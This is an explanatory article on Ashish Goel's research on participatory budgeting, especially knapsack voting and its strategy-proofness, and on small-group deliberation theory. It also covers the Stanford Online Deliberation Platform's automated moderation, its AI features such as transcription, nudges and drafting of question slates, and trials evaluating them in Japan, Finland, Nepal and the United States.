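# Ashish Goel's work on online deliberation and public input into AI

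## Who is Ashish Goel, and what did his research on voting and budgeting show?

Ashish Goel is a computer scientist and professor of management science and engineering at Stanford University, where he chairs the department. He leads the Crowdsourced Democracy Team, which writes software for public votes and discussions and studies the mathematics behind both. Cities have used its voting software to let residents decide how to spend part of a budget. The team also worked with political scientist James Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab to build the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which runs small video discussions without a human moderator. Meta and other organisations have used the platform to ask the public how AI should behave.

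Goel began working on democracy fairly late in his career. He took his doctorate at Stanford in 1999 and taught at the University of Southern California until 2002, according to Stanford University's profile page, *Ashish Goel*. His papers from the following decade mostly concern network routing, self-assembling molecules and auctions for search advertising. Perhaps the closest to voting is a 2005 paper on ballot-stuffing in eBay-like reputation systems. He has also worked at Twitter, Teapot and Stripe, which acquired Teapot, according to his home page, *Ashish Goel*. In *Why social choice*, a statement on Stanford University's site, he explains why he moved to social choice, the study of how societies make decisions. He considers the inability of major democracies to decide well and to hold deliberative conversations "one of the biggest problems facing our world". Because industry does little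 in this area, he thinks academics have to build and deploy systems as well as prove theorems.

His work joins two traditions that recruit people in opposite ways. In participatory budgeting, any eligible resident who turns up can vote directly on how to spend part of a public budget. Porto Alegre in Brazil started the practice in 1988, and Chicago's 49th Ward brought it to the United States in 2009. In a mini-public, organisers choose a group to mirror a population and bring it together to discuss a public question. In Fishkin's method, Deliberative Polling, organisers survey a representative sample, have participants discuss balanced materials in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again to see how their opinions have changed.

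### The budgeting platform

The team's voting software grew out of Widescope, an earlier Stanford project on the federal deficit. Its first city was Chicago: the team built a digital ballot for the 49th Ward's 2012 vote, as Goel, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2020) recount in *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting*. Boston, New York, Seattle, Cambridge in Massachusetts and Vallejo in California followed, along with Dieppe in Canada. Stanford Engineering's *How do you give voters a greater voice in their local governments?* puts the total at 120 elections for more than 100 local governments, which used the results to allocate about $75 million. A later count, by Gelauff and Goel (2024), in *Rank, Pack, or Approve*, passes 150 ballots since 2014. (Lodewijk Gelauff runs the platform with Goel.)

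Individual participatory budgeting elections are small. Boston's 2016 youth budget drew 4,176 voters, and New York's District 8 drew 271 in 2015. The team has published combined data from 125 elections as the *Participatory Budgeting Preferences Data Set* (Gelauff and Goel, 2024), which covers 1,499 projects and about 125,000 anonymised voters. It is an unusual body of evidence, with all the voters choosing among projects their city might actually build.

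The organiser of each election chooses the ballot format. On a K-approval ballot, a voter selects up to K projects, which is the traditional method in the United States. On a K-ranking ballot, the voter ranks up to K projects by value for money. A knapsack ballot lets the voter choose any number of projects as long as their total cost fits the budget. The software can also give voters tokens to spread across projects, or show them projects two at a time, but the team keeps those formats mainly for research.

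### Knapsack voting

Approval ballots don't account for cost, and that can change which projects win. Suppose a ward has 100 to spend. Project A costs 100, while B and C cost 50 each. Five residents can each approve as many projects as they like. All five approve A, and four of them also approve B and C. The ward funds projects in order of votes until the money runs out, so A takes the whole budget with five votes, against four each for B and C.

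With knapsack ballots, the same five people can each vote for A, or for B and C together, but not for all three. Two pick A and three pick B and C, so the ward funds B and C. Their preferences haven't changed. Everyone likes A, but most would rather have B and C for the same money, and an approval ballot doesn't let them express that.

In Goel's version, each voter submits a budget, which counts as one vote for every dollar it allocates. The winning budget consists of the dollars with the most votes. The main theorem of Goel and his colleagues is that this rule is strategy-proof, meaning that no voter can do better than to submit the budget they really want, whatever the other voters do.

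That result needs a particular assumption about what voters want. Let v_p be the amount that a voter would ideally give to project p, and w_p the amount that the project gets. The voter's loss is the sum over all projects of |w_p − v_p|. When both budgets spend the full amount B, this is the same as saying that the voter cares only about overlap, because

Σ min(v_p, w_p) = B − ½ Σ |w_p − v_p|.

The proof then replaces the unwanted dollars on a dishonest ballot with wanted ones, one at a time, until the ballot is honest. If a swap changes the outcome, either an unwanted dollar has dropped out or a wanted dollar has come in, so the overlap cannot shrink.

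Overlap is a crude model of what a voter wants. Under it, a resident who would spend the whole budget on a library gets no value from a playground or a car park, and values the library's last dollar as much as its first. The theorem also requires that the city can fund part of a project and that it spends the whole budget. For more general preferences, Goel and colleagues prove the weaker result that a voter always has a best ballot that never skips a project already set to win in favor of one the voter likes no better. They also show that groups can still gain by voting dishonestly. Suppose the budget is $2, two voters want all of it for project a, one wants $1 each for b and c, and one wants $1 each for d and e. If everyone votes honestly, a gets the whole budget. If the last two voters both back b and d instead, those projects tie with a, and under a suitable tie-break each of the two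 voters gets one dollar of what they wanted.

After the official approval vote in several cities, the team asked real voters to fill in an experimental knapsack ballot. The projects that won under knapsack voting were cheaper. In Boston in 2015 their average cost was 18% of the budget, against 27% for the approval winners, and across four elections the drop was about 30%. Boston voters took a median of 70 seconds on the knapsack ballot and 61 on the approval ballot, although they had already seen the projects when they started the knapsack ballot. The team also showed voters random pairs of projects and asked which gave more benefit per dollar. In Cambridge the knapsack winners agreed with those answers clearly better than the approval winners did (net agreement of 0.40 against 0.30, with standard errors near 0.02). In Boston the figures were 0.26 and 0.20, with standard errors near 0.05,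 which is too small a difference to rely on. Asking about benefit per dollar also somewhat favours knapsack voting, because that ballot makes voters think about cost. Goel and colleagues do not claim that knapsack voting leaves a city better off.

Gelauff and Goel later compared approval and knapsack ballots from the same voters in 17 elections. In 13 of them, voters picked significantly more expensive projects on average under approval, and in two the effect was reversed. The pattern disappears for each voter's single most expensive pick, which was significantly more expensive under approval in five elections and under knapsack in five others. So knapsack voting seems to make people more frugal in their smaller choices, not in general. They choose their big project, see what is left and add something small that fits. Councils budget this way too, and Gelauff and Goel suggest the pressure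 may be desirable.

Knapsack voting also has a practical drawback, because few people want to add up costs in a polling booth. Boston's 2016 vote, the platform's first official knapsack election, avoided this with a paper ballot on which voters ranked their top four projects by value for money. About 90% of voters used paper. The rankings, when interpreted as knapsack votes, produced the same set of winning projects as the digital ballots.

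### Fair shares and uneven turnout

In the worked example, the two residents who wanted A get nothing, although they are 40% of the voters. In *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem*, Fain, Goel and Munagala (2016) use a standard from game theory, called the core, under which these two could object. A budget is in the core if no group of voters could take its proportional share of the money and spend it in a way that every member of the group prefers. The two A voters' share is 40. If the ward can build part of A, and if only dollars on a voter's own ballot count as a benefit, both would be better off spending their 40 on A, so the knapsack result is outside the core.

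When Fain and colleagues computed core budgets from real votes on the Stanford platform, however, the results matched the budgets that maximised total benefit, and they concluded that the plain approval voting cities use produces fair outcomes in practice. They had to infer voters' preferences from their ballots, treating every ticked project that was funded as equally valuable, so the finding depends on that assumption. The core also rewards dishonesty, because a voter who expects others to fund a popular park can deny wanting it and claim a share of the budget for a pet project. Fain and colleagues designed a randomised procedure that makes the gain from such lies negligible in large electorates with suitably simple preferences.

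None of this helps people who never vote. In 2020 Austin, Texas, used the team's software to ask residents about the city's whole budget, including taxes. After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, responses rose from fewer than 40 a day to more than 3,300. People aged 18 to 34 supplied 72% of responses over the next two weeks, more than double their share of the population. In aggregate, respondents wanted to cut the police budget by 2.88%, or by 2.24% after the team reweighted the answers by age. With or without the reweighting, it was the only budget they wanted to cut.

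Reweighting by age cannot correct for differences between young people who answered and those who did not. Goel was unsure about reweighting at all. He told Stanford Engineering that he was "still not sure we did the right thing", and asked whether a city should instead "respect the passion" of people who mobilise. He was more interested in software that finds clusters of minority opinion without sorting people by demographics. A defender of mini-publics would probably answer that a random sample is meant to balance the influence of passionate people.

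### Decisions by small groups

When there are thousands of proposals, nobody can read them all before voting. Goel has worked on this problem since at least 2012. *Triadic Consensus* (Goel and Lee, 2012), written with his student David Lee, proposes a procedure in which nobody has to consider more than two proposals at once. Each participant submits one proposal. The procedure draws three participants at random, and each votes between the other two. Whoever gets two votes takes over the places of all three in the draw, and this repeats until one proposal is left. If opinions lie along a line, the middle of the three wins each round because both outer members prefer it to the far end, so extreme proposals gradually drop out. With 10,000 participants, each makes 177 comparisons on average, and the winner lands within 50 places of the exact median with 95% probability.

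Goel and Lee (2016), in *Towards large-scale deliberative decision-making*, extended the idea beyond the line and let the three members negotiate. They measure an outcome by its social cost, the sum of its distances from everyone's opinion. Their result applies to median graphs, which are maps of opinion where any three points have exactly one point that lies on shortest paths between every pair of them. Lines, trees and grids are median graphs, but graphs containing a triangle are not. On median graphs, groups of three get arbitrarily close to the minimum social cost as the population grows. Groups of two cannot always do this, because two people who disagree cannot tell which of them is the outlier, whereas in a group of three, two can outvote the third. Under a mild consistency condition, in some cases any sequence of two-person decisions, however long, ends with an expected social cost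 at least 9/8 of the minimum.

Pairs are easier to organise, though, and in *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (2017), Fain, Goel and colleagues gave each pair a third point of reference, the previous pair's decision. Two randomly chosen people bargain, and if they fail to agree, the previous decision stands. The outcome becomes the fallback for the next random pair. The model assumes Nash bargaining, in which the two pick the option that maximises the product of their gains over the fallback. On a median graph, this option is always the median of their two ideal points and the fallback.

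For example, if the current outcome is 60 on a scale of 0 to 100, a pair who want 20 and 50 will agree on 50, where each gains 10 and the product of their gains is 100. At 45, they would gain 15 and 5, for a product of 75. No move benefits both members of a pair who want 20 and 90, so the outcome stays at 60.

The expected social cost under this procedure approaches a limit of at most 1.208 times the minimum. It falls below 1.22 times the minimum within nine rounds, which take at most 20 people regardless of population size. No method that must pick one person's ideal point can guarantee better than a factor of 2. Outside median graphs, sequential bargaining guarantees only a factor of 3.

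That model leaves out the pull of the current outcome. *Anchored Sequential Deliberation* (Tu and Goel, 2026) adds it: before bargaining, both people shift a fraction λ of the way towards that outcome. In the example above, with λ at one half, the pair who would have moved from 60 to 50 stop at 55. In the long run this does not make the result worse, because the expected social cost never rises with λ and the worst-case bound does not change. But anchoring can slow the process. Without it, Tu and Goel's bound guarantees that seven rounds shrink the influence of the starting point to a hundredth of the scale; with λ at 0.8, it guarantees this only after 44. A real process that stops after a handful of rounds could therefore leave much of the power with whoever wrote the first draft. Their analysis covers only opinions on a line.

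The most recent theory on group size concerns voting. Suppose options A and B are 2 units apart. Of 100 voters, 49 stand exactly at A and 51 stand just past the midpoint towards B. B wins, although the voters' total distance to B is about 149, nearly three times their total distance to A, about 51. This can happen because the ballots record which option each voter prefers, but not that A's supporters care a lot and B's hardly at all. The ratio of the winner's total distance to the lowest possible total is called distortion. No voting rule based on rankings can guarantee a distortion below 3 if it is deterministic, or below 2.11 if it is randomised.

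Goel, Goyal and Munagala (2025), in *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation*, asked whether discussion before voting would help. In their scheme, random groups each discuss just two options and report the better one, and Copeland's rule, a standard tournament rule, combines the reports. They assume at first that a group picks the option with the smaller total distance to its members, as if those who care had persuaded those who barely do. In the example, any group of three with at least one member at A then picks A, and about 87% of random groups have one. Under this assumption, groups of three lower the guaranteed distortion to 2.78. In a looser model, where strength of feeling only raises the odds that a side prevails, groups of four lower it to 1.91. If every group named its favourite from the whole list instead of comparing two options, distortion could stay at 3 for any fixed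 group size. The paper mentions AI only briefly, as a mediator that can summarise and rephrase what participants say.

These guarantees apply to idealised conversations, in which nobody talks over anyone else, defers to the most confident speaker or misjudges what the others want, and every group reaches the outcome the model specifies. Goel and colleagues defend small groups partly by citing research in which conformity begins at around five people and candour declines above eight. The Stanford Crowdsourced Democracy Team describes its discussion platform as being for groups of 8 to 15, so the theorems about groups of three and four do not directly apply to it.

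The larger gap is that these models treat opinions as fixed. People bargain, vote and sometimes compromise, but they never learn anything that changes what they want. Goel and Lee acknowledge that their theorem finds the median of the original opinions, and that the right target is the median of the new ones if beliefs change. In Deliberative Polling, organizers survey participants twice because they expect opinions to change.

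## How does the platform run a discussion without a human moderator?

Between 1990 and 2017, Fishkin's centre organised more than 50 in-person deliberations on subjects ranging from energy policy in Texas to a constitutional change in Mongolia. A typical event brought 200 to 300 people together for several days. The organisers had to pay for travel and a venue, compensate the participants and train moderators for the small groups. In *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) consider these costs enough reason to try moving the method online.

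The need for human moderators was the harder limit on the number of discussions. In Stanford HAI's *A Moderator ChatBot for Civic Discourse* (2020), Alice Siu, then the centre's associate director, describes a dream of hundreds of thousands of groups deliberating at once, and says it would be "too hard to train thousands of human moderators" for that.

Software could take over partly because a moderator in Deliberative Polling has a narrow job, much of which is managing turns and keeping time. The centre's guidelines tell moderators to make sure that everyone speaks and that the group hears both sides, and otherwise to intervene as little as possible. Moderators are told not to express opinions, add outside information, correct false statements, take a show of hands or push for consensus.

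Organisers can also run a two-hour online session on one narrow question, whereas an in-person event might have to cover several topics over a weekend to justify the expense. Online sessions suit people who care for relatives or cannot easily travel. But Gelauff and colleagues say they have not managed to reproduce the camaraderie of coffee breaks and shared meals. Attendance is less predictable when signing up takes so little effort, and some people lack a quiet room or the technical skills to take part.

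Goel's role was senior oversight and fundraising. According to the chapter, Gelauff handled product management and strategic design, and Sukolsak Sakshuwong built the software architecture and the core of the original code. Many student developers also contributed, so the individual features are better credited to the team than to Goel.

The first pilots took place in 2018. The first deliberation with more than 100 people, on solar power in Tokyo, followed in April 2020, and the pandemic then increased demand. According to the Brown Institute's *2020-21 Magic Grant Profile*, automating tasks such as room assignment raised the platform's capacity from two or three simultaneous groups to 50. By the end of 2025, more than 30,000 people had taken part, and the team lists 54 deliberations with at least 100 participants each. The largest, which Meta sponsored in December 2022, assigned 7,863 people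 in 32 countries to 890 rooms. Some of the 54 were classroom exercises that made no attempt to mirror a population. (The platform is separate from the open-source system that Pei, Enríquez and colleagues (2025), from other teams at Stanford and MIT, present in *DELIBERATION.IO*.)

### Inside a room

The software picks participants at random from those who have opened their link, fills one room to its target size, then moves on to the next. Organisers used to send each person a link to a particular room, but they could not predict who would turn up, so room sizes varied too much. Assigning people on arrival mostly solves this, although latecomers often end up together in the last rooms.

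A participant watches some instructions, and the group members introduce themselves, which also lets them try the buttons. A recorded voice then introduces the first agenda item, and the main arguments for and against it appear on the screen. Participants don't converse with the system, although Stanford HAI called it a chatbot in 2020.

The software lets one person speak at a time and mutes everyone else. To speak, a participant clicks "Request to Speak". If nobody is talking, her microphone opens, her video gets bigger and a 45-second countdown starts. Otherwise she joins a queue that everyone can see. After her turn she can rejoin at the back. For something urgent, such as a sound problem or a request for clarification, a participant can interrupt for 15 seconds. The interruption pauses the speaker's countdown, and the person who interrupted must wait 15 seconds before doing so again.

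All this keeps the conversation orderly but probably makes it slow. If everyone in a room of 12 takes a full turn, one round lasts nine minutes, so a reply can come long after the remark that prompted it.

If nobody in the room speaks for 20 seconds, everyone gets a speaking nudge, an on-screen prompt that also highlights the request button. A participant who has been silent for a set time, typically 180 seconds, gets one privately. A human moderator would have to single that person out in front of the group. Goel told Stanford HAI that online, "we can give a targeted prompt to each individual". The software picks the wording at random from up to 20 texts in each language. Some use the participant's name, and others ask for their view on the listed argument that the room has discussed least. The team has tested whether nudges work, and later found that a fault had stopped them from appearing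 for about a year from February 2025.

When a participant thinks the group has exhausted an item, she can click "Move On", which starts a private poll. The group moves on if more than half of those who respond agree, with a minimum of two votes in favour. People who don't respond aren't counted, so if only three people in a room of 12 answer, two can end the discussion of that item. Since October 2024, organisers have been able to try an experimental setting that requires a larger majority early in an item.

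### Keeping time

Every room has to finish on schedule because participants usually go on to a shared session with experts. In a one-hour room, the final work on questions takes 15 minutes and the recorded instructions take about five, which leaves roughly 40 for discussion. Four items of equal weight would get 10 minutes each.

At nine minutes and again at 10, the software asks the group whether it has covered the arguments and points to the "Move On" button. If the group still hasn't voted to move on at 12 minutes (120% of the allotted time), the software closes the item. It lets the people already in the queue speak, then divides the remaining time equally among the other items. If the first item took 12 minutes, 28 are left, or about 9.3 for each of the other three. A group that finished its first item in four minutes would have 12 minutes for each of the others.

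The last item gets no extension. If the group in the first case keeps using the full 120%, the second item lasts 11.2 minutes and the third about 10.1, which leaves 6.7 for the fourth, little more than half as much time as the first. Organisers usually set the order of the items, so in talkative groups the order they choose also affects how much discussion each topic gets.

### Choosing the questions

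In most deliberations, each room ends by choosing two questions for the expert panel. Participants first submit one question each and rank the whole list. The group then discusses the questions in ranked order, so that it gets to the popular ones before time runs out. Participants can suggest improvements to a question, but only its author can edit it. About three minutes before the end, they rank the questions again to choose the first one for the panel, and then once more to choose the second.

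The software combines the rankings with the Borda score, which gives a question points for its position on each ballot. With three questions, a first place is worth two points, a second place one and a third place none. Suppose a room of 10 is discussing a new voting system, and its members propose these questions:

- A: What would the new system cost?
- B: Who would pay for it?
- C: Has it worked elsewhere?

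| Participants | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | A | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |

A scores 11 points, B scores 13 and C scores 6. B wins, although A has more first places, because nobody ranks B last.

If the room sent its top two, both would be about money, so it votes again after choosing B. Seven people originally preferred A to C, but if three of them now feel that B covers the subject well enough, C beats A six votes to four.

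The Borda score is not strategy-proof, unlike the knapsack rule that Goel and his colleagues analysed. If A's four supporters had put B last, A would have won with 11 points, against 10 for C and 9 for B. This weakness seems tolerable when the vote is to choose a question for a panel.

A large event can still produce hundreds of questions, while the panel has time for perhaps five to 15. An administrator can have the software choose a slate from the participants' own questions, or have a language model write new ones that each cover a cluster of similar questions. In *Question the Questions* (2025), De, Gelauff and colleagues, including Goel, gave GPT-4o all the proposed questions and asked for a set number of specific, concise ones in the same style. The platform shows the administrator which original questions each new one resembles, so the panel's moderator can tell participants which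 questions reflect their concerns. De and colleagues also audited how well both kinds of slate represent participants. They think participants' own questions may be better for trust and transparency, while a language model can produce a slate quickly even at a large event.

### What the AI does

The platform runs discussions mostly with ordinary software, such as a queue, timers and votes. AI transcribes speech as people talk, estimates how toxic and how relevant each contribution is, and tracks which listed arguments the group has discussed. This tracking supplies the text for some of the nudges. After the rooms finish, AI can draft the question slate. The team thinks it could also draft agendas for human experts to vet.

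Gelauff and colleagues argue that AI should support the people in a deliberation, not replace them. They want participants to exchange views with one another and run the discussion themselves, without deferring to a moderator persona. They are most cautious where AI could change a conversation irreversibly, and they require human involvement in "most AI-interventions in live discussions". Nudges are an exception. The software sends them without anyone's approval, but their arguments come from material that people have already vetted.

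The platform has become more cautious in handling abusive speech. In 2020, a high toxicity score triggered a poll of the other participants, and a majority could cut the speaker off for a few minutes. Now the poll result goes to a human supervisor, who decides whether to warn the speaker, mute them for a while or block them. Participants can also report one another.

The rooms have no moderator, but a few administrators usually supervise an event, with helpers and a technical helpdesk. They can follow transcripts and enter rooms without the participants seeing them. Administrators can also force a room to move on or speak to it directly. This saves on staffing because a small team can cover many rooms.

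This arrangement depends on someone noticing trouble. Goel acknowledged in 2020 that a human moderator can read body language, anticipate sensitive topics and sense undercurrents in a group, and that a chatbot cannot do these things well. A toxicity score won't detect that a participant has gone quiet because she feels patronised, and after three minutes the platform nudges her just as it would someone who is bored.

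### The costs of neutrality

The platform does not fact-check participants, so a false claim stands unless another participant objects, the group asks the experts about it, or the vetted arguments on the screen include the correct information. Fishkin's human moderators aren't allowed to correct false claims either, so automation did not create this problem. The rule exists because a moderator who corrects some statements and misses others can seem to be taking sides, and participants may start looking to the moderator for the right answer.

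Although the platform stays neutral during the discussion, whoever writes the agenda has a lot of power. The platform nudges participants towards neglected arguments, but only those on the organisers' list. Participants can raise other points, but the software doesn't help keep them under discussion. The balance of the discussion therefore depends heavily on how the list is vetted beforehand.

The team also had to weigh equity against clarity in the speaking queue. It tried a weighted queue, which was slightly more equitable but harder for participants to understand. Tests of early prototypes favoured the transparent queue, where people can see who is next. That choice is easy to defend, since a participant who keeps losing her place for reasons she can't see may well suspect bias. But a first-come queue favours people who are quick to click, and it relies on nudges to get others to speak.

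### AI that writes a group's statement

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine gives AI a much larger role. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues introduced it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Participants, in groups of up to five, each write an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without talking to each other. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses the predicted rankings to run a simulated election and shows the group the leading statements. The members rank these themselves and criticise the winner, and the system then produces revised versions for another vote.

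The experiments involved 5,734 participants. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to Harvard Chan School's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. AI-mediated discussion also reduced disagreement within groups, while unmediated discussion did not.

The main argument for this approach is scale. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, point out that no human mediator could combine a thousand opinions. They imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of 10, with the AI finding common ground at each table, then among clusters of 10 tables, and finally among the clusters. People who never meet may also be more candid, because they don't have to worry about how they come across. The process also produces a text, which is useful to a party drafting a platform or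 to governments negotiating an agreement.

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks. Participants who never interact have little chance to build trust or empathy. It is hard to check whether a statement that condenses 1,000 opinions reflects what people wrote, and a system that seeks wide endorsement could produce bland statements in large groups. The original design did not assess whether opinions were well informed, so it is no better than the Stanford platform at catching false claims.

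Critics object to the aim itself. Palomo Hernández (2025) argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the machine puts humans in a secondary role. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe questions what kind of agreement an AI "generator of consensus" produces. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe as saying that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas never argued that deliberation should be structured to end in consensus.

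Goel's work with Tu on anchoring suggests another worry about the influence of a first draft. In the Habermas Machine experiments, the AI wrote that draft, and the process stopped after one round of critiques. The comparison is loose, though, because Tu and Goel modelled bargaining between pairs.

The better approach depends on what the organisers need. Deliberative Polling is meant to find out what individuals think after hearing one another, so a joint statement would add little and might distort the final survey by pulling people towards the group's text. The Stanford platform would be much less useful to an organisation that needs wording its members can accept, because each room produces two questions and no position.

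The Stanford platform and the Habermas Machine could work together, since Tessler and colleagues treat managing a live conversation as a separate task from writing statements. They suggest that the Habermas Machine could let a deliberative poll produce new policy proposals. The Stanford platform would have to relax its rule against summarising what participants think to allow this.

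## How well does automated moderation work?

In a room without a moderator, participants might be satisfied even though two people did most of the talking, or they might share the time evenly but reason badly. Researchers have tested the platform on participants' satisfaction, on how opinions shift, on who speaks and, less directly, on the quality of what people say. Much of this evidence comes from the platform's builders. Goel co-wrote the earliest comparison with an in-person event, the study of speaking nudges and the audit of question slates. His colleague Gelauff also co-wrote a study of a trial in Nepal. Researchers at two Finnish universities led the most informative trial, and Young Jee Kim alone wrote the main study of unequal participation.

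### Satisfaction and changes of opinion

*Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023) is the earliest comparison. It compares surveys and platform data from an online Deliberative Poll in Japan with the results of an earlier, moderated in-person poll on a very similar topic. Participants were about as satisfied online, and the team concluded that the platform performs on a par with a moderated event. The platform's records list only one large Japanese deliberation from those years, the April 2020 event on solar power in Tokyo, with 157 people in 15 rooms.

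This design provides only limited support for a claim of parity. Participants were not randomly assigned to the two formats, so the groups may have differed in ways that affected their answers. The online participants also lacked both a moderator and a shared physical room, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. If people liked staying at home but missed the moderator, those effects could cancel out.

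A Finnish trial separates them. *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista* (2024) describes a "Citizens' Parliament" that Grönlund, Herne and colleagues held in November 2023 on four citizens' initiatives, two about drugs and two about fuel taxes. The organisers invited 30,000 Finns, of whom 2,333 volunteered and 671 took part. They assigned each person by lot to a hotel in Helsinki, a Zoom group or the platform. Participants met for a weekend in groups of about ten. The same moderators led the hotel and Zoom groups. There were more than 20 of them, according to Sitra (2024), the Finnish innovation fund that helped pay for the event.

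| Format | Participants | Very or fairly satisfied | Very satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, with a moderator | 200 | 95% | 70% |
| Zoom, with a moderator | 234 | 93% | 46% |
| The platform | 237 | 83% | 39% |

The drop in satisfaction online was mostly a shift from "very satisfied" to "fairly satisfied". Overall satisfaction was ten points lower on the platform than on Zoom, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance with groups of this size. On nearly every survey item, people who met in person gave the best ratings and people on the platform the worst, although all three groups were very positive. Grönlund and colleagues conclude that the format affected how constructive and respectful the discussions were.

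The lack of a human moderator may not explain the whole drop, since the platform also imposes a queue and 45-second turns. The 83% may also be slightly too high. The platform's records show 266 people assigned to rooms for this event, 29 more than in the Finnish report. Some of the extra 29 may be people who logged in twice, but others may have left early because they disliked the experience.

The result for opinions is better. Grönlund and colleagues say that the format did not affect people's ability to form an opinion, and Gelauff and colleagues, in their chapter on the platform's design, describe the opinion shifts as similar in all three formats. Across the three formats combined, average support for a trial of supervised drug-use rooms rose from 5.5 to 6.2 on a scale of 0 to 10. Support for legalising cannabis also rose, and support for each of the two fuel-tax initiatives fell by 1.2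 points. The share of correct answers to eight factual questions rose from 30% to 56%.

This is the best evidence in the platform's favour, because participants were randomly assigned to use it. Still, a trial with 200 to 237 people in each format could probably miss a difference of a few tenths of a point, and the whole shift on drug-use rooms was only 0.7 points. "Similar" therefore means that the researchers found no clear difference between the formats, not that they showed the formats to be equivalent.

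Kaisa Herne, who co-led the project, called automated discussion "considerably less expensive" in Sitra's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament*. An organiser who mainly wants to measure considered opinion can probably accept less satisfied participants in exchange for the saving, but a parliament that hopes to build trust by consulting people repeatedly has more reason to pay for moderators.

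Reul and colleagues ran a second randomised trial in Nepal in May 2025, on agricultural policy. The platform hosted 268 people in 40 rooms for a single 90-minute session. Participants had audio but no video, and the final phase differed from the usual one. According to Gelauff and colleagues, the Finnish findings "mostly hold" there despite greater technical difficulties. That is encouraging for countries with poor internet connections. However, the summary comes from the platform's builders, and both trials were still under peer review when they wrote it.

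### Who does the talking

Finnish participants gave an average of 9.3 out of 10 to the statement that they got enough turns to speak. A survey like this cannot show whether speaking time was equal, because people can be content with a small share.

In *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?*, Kim (2025) used the platform's logs to analyse 9,810 speeches from a two-day event in May 2021, where 664 young Americans discussed electoral reform, climate policy and economic inequality. With race and education held constant, men spoke 34% longer than women on the first day and 54% longer on the second. White participants spoke 22% and 27% longer than participants of colour, and graduates spoke 30% and 54% longer than people still studying for a bachelor's degree.

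On the first day, 61 of 589 people said nothing, as did 39 of 544 on the second. The odds of silence on the first day were almost four times as high for people with less education than the undergraduates. But most of the variation in who talked was among people of the same sex, race and education.

In the Japanese comparison, Gelauff and colleagues reported preliminary evidence that men and women participated more equally on the platform than in person, and good results across income and education. This could be consistent with the American data, since a gap can be narrower online than in person and still be wide. Kim had no human-moderated group to compare with, so the American data cannot show whether a human moderator would have done better. They show that a queue open to everyone does not by itself produce equal speaking time.

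Kim found no consistent evidence that the people who talked more got their way. Each room's average opinion moved towards the view its advantaged members had held at the start in 48% to 58% of cases, depending on how Kim defined advantage, which is close to chance. Kim also tested whether individuals moved towards the most expressive quarter of their room. There was no clear overall effect on six of eight issues, and the effects on the other two ran in opposite directions.

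Advantaged participants somewhat dominated the conversation but not its outcome, at least in this sample, which was mostly students and not representative. Briefing materials and expert panels may have limited the influence of those who spoke most, because participants' opinions did not depend only on the discussion. Critics of deliberation could still object that unequal speaking time is unfair regardless of its effect on opinions, and that perspectives nobody voiced could not have changed anyone's mind.

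### Do the nudges help?

The platform deals with silence mainly by nudging quiet participants to speak. Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues (2024) could test these nudges properly in *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* because the software skips some at random, typically 15%. Their data cover English-language rooms in events held between July 2022 and March 2024. The software sent 27,899 nudges to individual participants who had gone quiet and skipped another 5,222.

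Among nudged participants, 10.4% asked to speak within 30 seconds, compared with 6.4% of those whose nudge the software had skipped. This is a relative increase of 65%, or about four percentage points, so it takes roughly 25 nudges to get one extra request. The first nudge a person receives works best, with a response rate of around 15%, and by the fourth the rate is about the same as with no nudge.

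Because nudges were skipped at random, this is the clearest causal result about any single feature of the platform. But it covers only the next half-minute, and some of those people might have spoken a little later anyway. The experiment also does not show whether nudges narrow the gaps that Kim measured over a whole day.

Gelauff and colleagues disclose in an appendix to their chapter that from February 2025 to February 2026, the software logged speaking nudges as shown but did not display them. At least 12 of the 54 large deliberations they list fall within that period, including the Nepal trial and the November 2025 deliberations on AI agents, frontier AI and AI wearables. Participants in those deliberations still had the queue, the timers and the agenda.

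The fault matters for any claim that the platform drew out quiet people at those events, but it does not invalidate the opinions participants reported. It also spoils that year's logs for research on nudges. A researcher who compared "sent" with "skipped" nudges would be comparing two groups that saw no nudges, and might wrongly conclude that nudges have no effect. The Japanese event, Kim's data, the Finnish trial and the 2024 nudge study all predate the fault. The Nepal result, if it holds up, suggests that opinions can shift much as they do in person even without nudges.

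### The quality of what people say

Nudges would be a poor bargain if they produced filler. To check, Gelauff, Dindukurthi and their co-authors had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, rate individual contributions. For each one, the model received the topic, everything the room had already said on that agenda item, and the contribution itself. It then rated from 1 to 5 how far it agreed that the contribution:

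- includes examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point
- introduces novel ideas, perspectives or solutions
- builds on the proposal and on earlier statements
- raises points likely to improve the discussion that follows

Eight research assistants from the lab rated 30 of the same statements. The team compared each assistant, and the model, with the average of the remaining assistants. The model came closer to that average than single annotators did. Pairs of annotators beat the model on the use of examples but lost on the other three criteria, and groups of three beat it on all four. Since three annotators would cost too much for most events, the team considers the model, which costs under $4 for a 45-minute discussion, a reasonable substitute.

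The benchmark is shaky. It has only thirty statements, and the assistants agreed only weakly on novelty and on whether a statement would help the discussion, and moderately on the other two criteria. On average, the model scored statements 0.64 points lower than the humans did on examples and 0.42 points lower on novelty, but higher on the remaining criteria.

With this method, Gelauff and colleagues found that contributions after a nudge scored 0.03 to 0.07 points higher than contributions after a skipped nudge. When they compared 607 people's nudged contributions with the same people's other contributions, the average differences were within about 0.02 points of zero. A bias that affected every statement equally would not affect these comparisons. A bigger worry is that the team excluded statements of fewer than 100 characters, so a reply to a nudge such as "I agree with that" would not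 have lowered the average.

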